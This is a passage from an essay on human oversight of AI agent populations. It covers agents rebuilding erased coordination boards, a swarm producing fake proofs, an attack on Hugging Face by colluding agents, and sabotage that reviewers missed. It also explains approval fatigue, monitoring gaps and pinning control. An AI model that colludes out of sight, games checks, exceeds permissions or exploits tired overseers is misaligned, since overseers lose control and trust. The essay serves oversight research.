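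This works only on a channel the overseer controls. When responders erased the board that OpenAI's agents had improvised, the agents soon replaced it. If the company had provided an official board for suitable tasks, the agents might have had less reason to build their own, and the official board would have left a readable record. But the agents might not have used it, especially for plans they knew were forbidden. Researchers could test this by giving matched groups of agents the same tasks, with and without an official board, and counting the unofficial channels that appear.

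An official channel can also carry cheats, as DeepMind's library did. Removing channels isn't enough, because agents can still coordinate through public information, as the sellers in Anthropic's pricing game did.

### Sandboxed agent economies

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, applies the same idea to whole markets. They define a sandbox economy as a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. It can arise by design or by accident, and its boundary with the human economy can be more or less permeable. They expect a large and highly permeable one to arise by accident unless people change course. A crash among the agents could then spread to people's savings and jobs.

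Sealing the economy off completely would make it useless, because agents could not buy or sell anything that people want. Tomašev and colleagues suggest partial barriers, such as a separate currency for agents and human oversight of its exchange for ordinary money. Suppose agents can trade tokens with each other as fast as they like, but converting tokens to dollars takes 24 hours. If a pricing error sends all the tokens to one agent in ten minutes, overseers have most of a day to reverse the trades before anyone loses money.

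A barrier like this is much less useful when the harm isn't financial, since a stolen password does damage before any tokens are exchanged. One company also can't create the barrier alone. Tomašev and colleagues point out that permeability depends on everyone's choices, and a business that lets its agents trade directly for dollars may gain an advantage over those that wait.

Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, illustrate this with a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that ignore the warning catch all the fish, so more boats may ignore the next warning. Bariach and Law conclude that overseers should work on the incentives in agents' shared environment as seriously as on the agents themselves. Slowing the boats down would not help if those that ignored warnings still got the fish.

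### How a few agents can overturn a convention

An overseer can also try to change a population from within. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested how conventions form and how a minority can replace them. The experiments used groups of 24 agents, each group running one of four models. In every interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a list of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered only their last five interactions and did not know they belonged to a group.

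With three of the four models, every agent in a group was using the same name by about the 15th round. The fourth, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 settled on a name in about as many rounds as groups of 24, so capping group size may do little to make conventions form more slowly.

The groups also had preferences that their members lacked. Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose Q and M about equally often, but groups favoured M. The bias towards M appeared by the third interaction. Agents that had failed to match twice, playing M and then Q, chose M next 85% of the time, while those that had failed with Q and then M chose Q only 45% of the time. Such differences, repeated across the group, led it towards M.

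The researchers then took groups that had already settled on a name and added committed agents, which always used the other one. The share needed to convert everyone else varied widely. With Llama 3, 2%, or one agent in a group of 48, was enough to overturn the weaker name. With Llama 2, overturning the stronger name took a majority of 67%. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker name without any committed agents.

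An overseer might therefore be able to steer a population by adding a few well-behaved agents, but would first have to test whether this works for the particular model and convention. An attacker could use the same method. The models in the experiment are also old, and no group mixed different models.

The result about committed minorities applies best to behaviour that agents adopt because others do. In the naming game, an agent gained only by matching its partner. In DeepMind's first research swarm, the cheats kept earning credit whatever the others did, so the whistleblowers could not make cheating less rewarding by refusing to join in.

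### Pinning control

Committed agents may have more effect if the overseer chooses their positions in the network carefully. In pinning control, a method from the study of networks, a controller acts directly on a few members and relies on their links to influence the rest.

Suppose an unwanted behaviour grows at rate a in each agent, while each agent also moves towards the average behaviour of the others at rate w. The overseer holds a share p of the agents at the desired behaviour. In a large population where everyone influences everyone equally, the pinned agents pull the others back at a rate of about wp, so the behaviour dies out if

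p > a/w.

For a cheat that doubles every five minutes, a is 0.139 per minute. If w is 0.5 per minute, the overseer has to pin about 28% of the agents. If w is below 0.139, the agents attend too little to each other for pinning to control the cheat.

The delay τ does not appear in this condition. The pinned agents behave the same way whatever the others do, so they don't need up-to-date measurements. However, they must know in advance what good behaviour is, which is difficult when the pattern is new.

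The shape of the interaction graph can reduce the number of agents that need to be pinned. If all the agents follow one orchestrator, pinning the orchestrator is enough, provided w is greater than a. Pinning one of its subagents would have almost no effect. In 2002, Xiaofan Wang and Guanrong Chen showed that in networks where a few members have most of the links, controlling those members takes far fewer controllers than controlling members chosen at random. Similarly, in the market model by Johnson and colleagues, adding a few agents with carefully chosen strategies can prevent a crash entirely.

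An overseer has to find the influential agents while they are still influential. The later PHASEONE agent would have been a good candidate for pinning, but investigators did not understand its role until a month afterward. It is also unclear how much the loss of the main coordinators slowed the attack on Hugging Face, because many other agents stopped at the same moment.

### Acting on an outdated description

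A late correction can be worse than none. Suppose the shop's agents had switched at noon from early closures to needless refunds. At 12:35 the engineer, still working from the morning's description, introduces a score that rewards agents when customers don't write again. Customers who have just received a needless refund have no reason to write, so the new score rewards the agents for handing out more refunds.

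The older a description of the population is, the more likely it is to be out of date. If a population changes its main activity at random, once every four hours on average, a description that is t hours old is still true with probability e^(−t/4). After three and a half hours, that is about 42%. If a mistaken correction does as much harm as a correct one does good, the overseer should recheck any description more than about 2.8 hours old before acting on it, because the probability that it is still true has fallen below 50%. A fresh check that takes ten minutes raises the probability to 96%.

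Checking what the agents are doing now is worthwhile even when the overseer is already late, unless the harm is growing so fast that a ten-minute delay matters. In that case, a short pause is safer than a specific remedy, because it stops whatever the agents are doing and gives the overseer time to check. The overseer can also set a remedy to expire. If the new score lapses after a day unless someone confirms that it still reduces repeat complaints without raising refunds, a mistaken description leaves the shop with bad incentives for only a day.

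## What human oversight can mean at this speed

In the online shop, staff spent 115 minutes describing the early closures, choosing a remedy and applying it. Software can do much of that work faster, so the shop's owner has to decide what people should still do.

### Three roles for a person

| Role | What the person does | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Approving | Allows or refuses each action before the agent takes it | An employee confirms every closure |
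| Supervising | Watches agents at work and interrupts when something looks wrong | An employee follows the agents on a screen and can pause them |
| Setting rules | Chooses limits, alarm thresholds and audits in advance | The head of support has the notes file lock if repeat complaints double |

The engineer Thomas Sheridan studied the supervising role in aircraft and remote-controlled machines, which he called "supervisory control". *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) applies his framework to 19 developers and their coding agents. Most people mix the roles. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers start overseeing an agent when they configure it and plan its task, and then check its work. A rule can also put a person back in the approving role, for example if the head of support requires an employee to confirm any refund over $100.

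The cheating in DeepMind's first swarm, where 100 agents produced 34 fake proofs in 27 minutes, is a useful test of each role. If every agent acts once every ten seconds and a person needs 30 seconds to judge an action, approving everything would take 300 people. With only one approver, the agents would have to wait, and the swarm would run 300 times more slowly. The 27 minutes of cheating would take more than five days. Agents can't act before the approver has judged the action, but the approver can still mistake a fake proof for a real one, and there is little point in running 100 agents that slowly.

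An owner could require approval only for actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that 0.8% of agent actions through the company's API were irreversible. At that rate, the swarm would need two or three approvers instead of 300. Those approvers might never have seen the fake proofs, though, because adding a proof to a library looks easy to undo.

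A supervisor who spent a minute on each agent could have looked at 27 of them during the cheating. If all 14 agents that eventually cheated had done so from the start, the supervisor would have had a 98% chance of looking at one or more of them. At five minutes per agent, the chance falls to about 53%. The real odds were lower because the cheats joined gradually.

A rule can take effect within seconds, but only if someone has chosen the right measurement and threshold. The swarm's proofs arrived about 1.9 times as fast once the cheating began, so a rule that froze the library when the rate doubled would have narrowly missed it. A threshold of 1.5 would have caught the cheating, but might also have frozen the library whenever honest agents had a productive 15 minutes. An audit the next day would probably have revealed the flaw in the proof checker in time to protect the next run.

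### How approval becomes routine

Anthropic's paid testers stopped fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar decline over months. It compared the earlier and later halves of the reviews done by each of 400 people who regularly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of their reviews.

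Routine is a plausible part of the explanation for both changes. Approval rose more with a reviewer's own experience than with the calendar date, whereas better code from an updated agent would have reached all its reviewers at about the same time. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise. But the agents' code may have improved, which would also explain both changes, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality.

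Some users hardly read permission requests. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read them carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Repeated approval is weak evidence that a person trusts an agent. Developers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping reviews when they were short of time. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success in training, agents may learn to write confident plans that tired people can skim. They have not measured this effect.

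### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers estimate the number of robots one person can handle as

N/I + 1,

where N is how long a robot can work before it needs attention and I is how long each period of attention takes. For an agent that works alone for ten minutes and then needs five minutes of help, the answer is three. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 people who regularly run several coding agents, and three at once was the most common number.

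If agents work alone for 45 minutes, the formula gives ten agents per person. But each agent then goes 45 minutes without attention, long enough for a half-hour pattern to begin and end. The formula estimates how many agents a person can keep working, which may be more than that person can oversee.

One person cannot read everything that even a single agent writes. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents writing 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an adult reads about five, so it would take six to nine readers to follow one agent's full output.

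Sixteen developers did short coding tasks with and without a dashboard that showed what each agent was doing and which ones needed help. With the dashboard, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised about one more agent at the busiest moment. However, they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. The study was small, but it suggests that a tool can help people run more agents without helping them oversee each one better.

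Experienced users seem to move from approving each action to supervising. In Anthropic's data, new users of Claude Code let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% to 9% of the agent's turns. Anthropic concludes that people don't need to approve every action as long as they can intervene when it matters. But users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Danger is not among the five reasons listed, so we can learn little from these figures about how often supervisors prevent harm.

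Supervisors may miss sabotage, or accept it despite a warning. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitor warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code.

### How much time a takeover needs

Most research on how quickly people can take over from a machine comes from driving. In a 2013 simulator study, Christian Gold and colleagues warned drivers of an automated car either five or seven seconds before they had to take over. Drivers who had five seconds decided faster but drove worse. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton let drivers take over in their own time, and the drivers took from 2 to 26 seconds. A deadline that suits the average driver would therefore be too short for many.

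The time drivers need to take over from an automated car is a poor guide to how long people need to take over from AI agents. A driver who looks up can see the road, but someone called in to take over a population of agents has to reconstruct what they have been doing. Pausing the agents is easier than taking over, because the person only has to know that something is wrong.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, argue that agents make a military operator's work harder and shorten the time available to intervene. An operator's presence therefore does not prove that anyone is overseeing the system. The researchers reviewed 240 testing practices but left it to later research to determine whether operators can supervise such systems, because that requires experiments with people.

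### Rules that return the decision to a person

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three ways of controlling an AI assistant. The 113 participants, none with a software background, each oversaw the same simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget. One group was asked to approve each action. In the second group, an AI model referred some actions to the participant. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data.

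| | Approve every action | AI model refers some actions | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

Advance rules gave the least protection because most participants avoided committing themselves. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The firm rules worked as intended. The "never" rules blocked all 31 unrequested actions they covered, and the "allow" rules let 15 through. In the second group, too, unrequested actions went ahead because people permitted them. The AI model referred all seven to participants, who approved them 46% of the time.

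The experiment took about 11 minutes and nothing real was at stake. Yan also recruited some of the rules group later, outside the random assignment. Experts who set rules for a company's agents might be more decisive than these participants. Still, participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so feeling in control is not good evidence of being protected.

Firm rules can fail too. In a separate test, Yan examined software that sorts agents' tools into categories so that rules can apply to them. The software let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have stopped. The developers in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions but still did more than anyone had asked.

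### Treating attention as scarce

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes overseeing agents as more about allocating attention than giving commands. The simplest way to save attention is for agents to ask fewer questions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that letting Claude Code work freely inside a sandbox cut permission requests by 84%. The system in *Options, Not Clicks* reuses a person's earlier consent within set limits and allowed 41.9% of actions without asking again.

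*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that cutting approval requests improved safety only if the remaining requests were the ones that mattered. It simulated sessions in which fatigue made a person more likely to approve each successive request. The rate of fatigue was an assumption, but the conclusion is plausible, since a person can't refuse an action that the software never refers to them.

People may pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of single actions, according to Anthropic. Many of those rejections may be about preferences, so the figures don't show that people would notice a dangerous plan.

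Summaries let people follow a population over hours without reading every message. The dashboard study tested a version of this with a few coding agents, but it measured productivity, not how many harmful patterns people caught. A summary can also mislead, just as the rising score in DeepMind's swarm hid the cheating.

Other designs would replace text with pictures, because people can spot an odd shape or colour faster than they can read. Software might colour each word by a probe's deception score, or show a population as moving dots coloured by what each agent is doing. These proposals have not been tested to see whether they help people catch a harmful pattern, and such displays can only show what their designers chose to measure.

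Mitchell and colleagues focus on keeping overseers alert through breaks, rotating staff, and having people record their own judgement before they see the agent's. They also suggest planting known errors in agents' work to check whether reviewers catch them, much as airports add images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. They base these recommendations on research into older kinds of automation and did not test them on people overseeing agents. They acknowledge that tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could misuse the results.

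### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. They must also stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. How much oversight is necessary depends on the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

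These duties will take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as those in education and the justice system, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gives late technical standards as one reason for the changes.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve every action, though two people must normally verify a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. Rules and later audits alone would probably not satisfy the article, because someone must be able to monitor the system and intervene while it is in use. But the article sets no deadline for intervening. Standards bodies and courts would have to decide whether a stop button that staff press after an hour counts as effective oversight of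 a half-hour pattern.

These duties will not apply to many agents. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The shop's complaint agents would probably not be high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues also consider the oversight rules ill-suited to systems meant to run largely unsupervised. The article also assigns duties for each system rather than for populations, so agents with different owners may cause harm together even if every owner complies.

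The EU's data protection law, in force since 2018, already generally lets people ask for human intervention when an automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. This protects people who know about a decision and can wait for a review, but it does not require anyone to watch the agents as they work.

### Monitoring that does not yet exist

*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) argues that regulators assume companies have monitoring systems that nobody has yet built in mature form. Its example is a bank whose agents check new customers' identities and credit histories. Recording every step would be expensive, and other companies would hold much of the data. Detecting problems immediately would require more computing power. Staff with the right expertise would then have to judge whether a flagged decision was discriminatory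 or merely debatable. In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it.

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring risky uses more heavily and agreeing on a common format for records. They also recommend sampling, which internet companies use to log perhaps one packet of data in a thousand. Sampling saves money but is a poor way to catch short-lived patterns. At ten actions a second, logging one in a thousand records only 18 actions in half an hour.

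Judging by their own figures, cost may be a smaller obstacle than they imply. Anthropic cut the extra computation for one of its safety filters from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more intensive one only on suspicious cases. In August 2026, a month after the article appeared, Anthropic also made its monitor the default on most Claude Code plans and stopped charging for it there. This shows that a developer can afford to monitor its own product. The bank would still lack staff to judge the alarms and records from other companies.

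Srikumar and Nguyen also consider the objection that companies should restrict what agents can do instead of monitoring them. They reply that restrictions only work against failures someone has predicted. This is overstated, since holding every new proof, for example, also works against tricks nobody predicted. But restrictions can fail, as OpenAI's ban on internet access did in its ExploitGym tests, and owners find out about such failures through monitoring.

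### Whether people must be able to follow events

Supporters of automatic control under preset rules can point out that people are often inattentive as well as slow. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions in which users approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those that used Anthropic's automatic monitor. The two groups of users may have been doing different work, so the monitor may not explain the whole difference.

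Mitchell and colleagues argue that people need to stay engaged because nobody can list every way an agent might fail. They draw on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for the rare case the machine can't handle. This also threatens control through rules set in advance, since someone who never watches agents work may lose the knowledge needed to write good rules.

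One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine waits while the user judges its results, whereas an agent acts. Some of their evidence that AI use weakens people's skills comes from tasks such as essay writing, so it is unclear how much skill overseers of agents would lose. Mitchell and colleagues want agents to stop for deliberate checks at important moments, which would slow the agents down. Davenport goes further and proposes outlawing large swarms.

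How much agents would have to slow down depends on how much they write. At ten seconds a message, ten people reading around the clock would have needed about a month to get through the messages from the Navier–Stokes effort, and each would have read only a tenth of them. The board used in the attack on Hugging Face carried about ten messages a minute, so two people at a time, working in shifts, could have kept up with most of it. They would have had more than two days to see that agents meant to work alone were helping each other cheat before the attack began.
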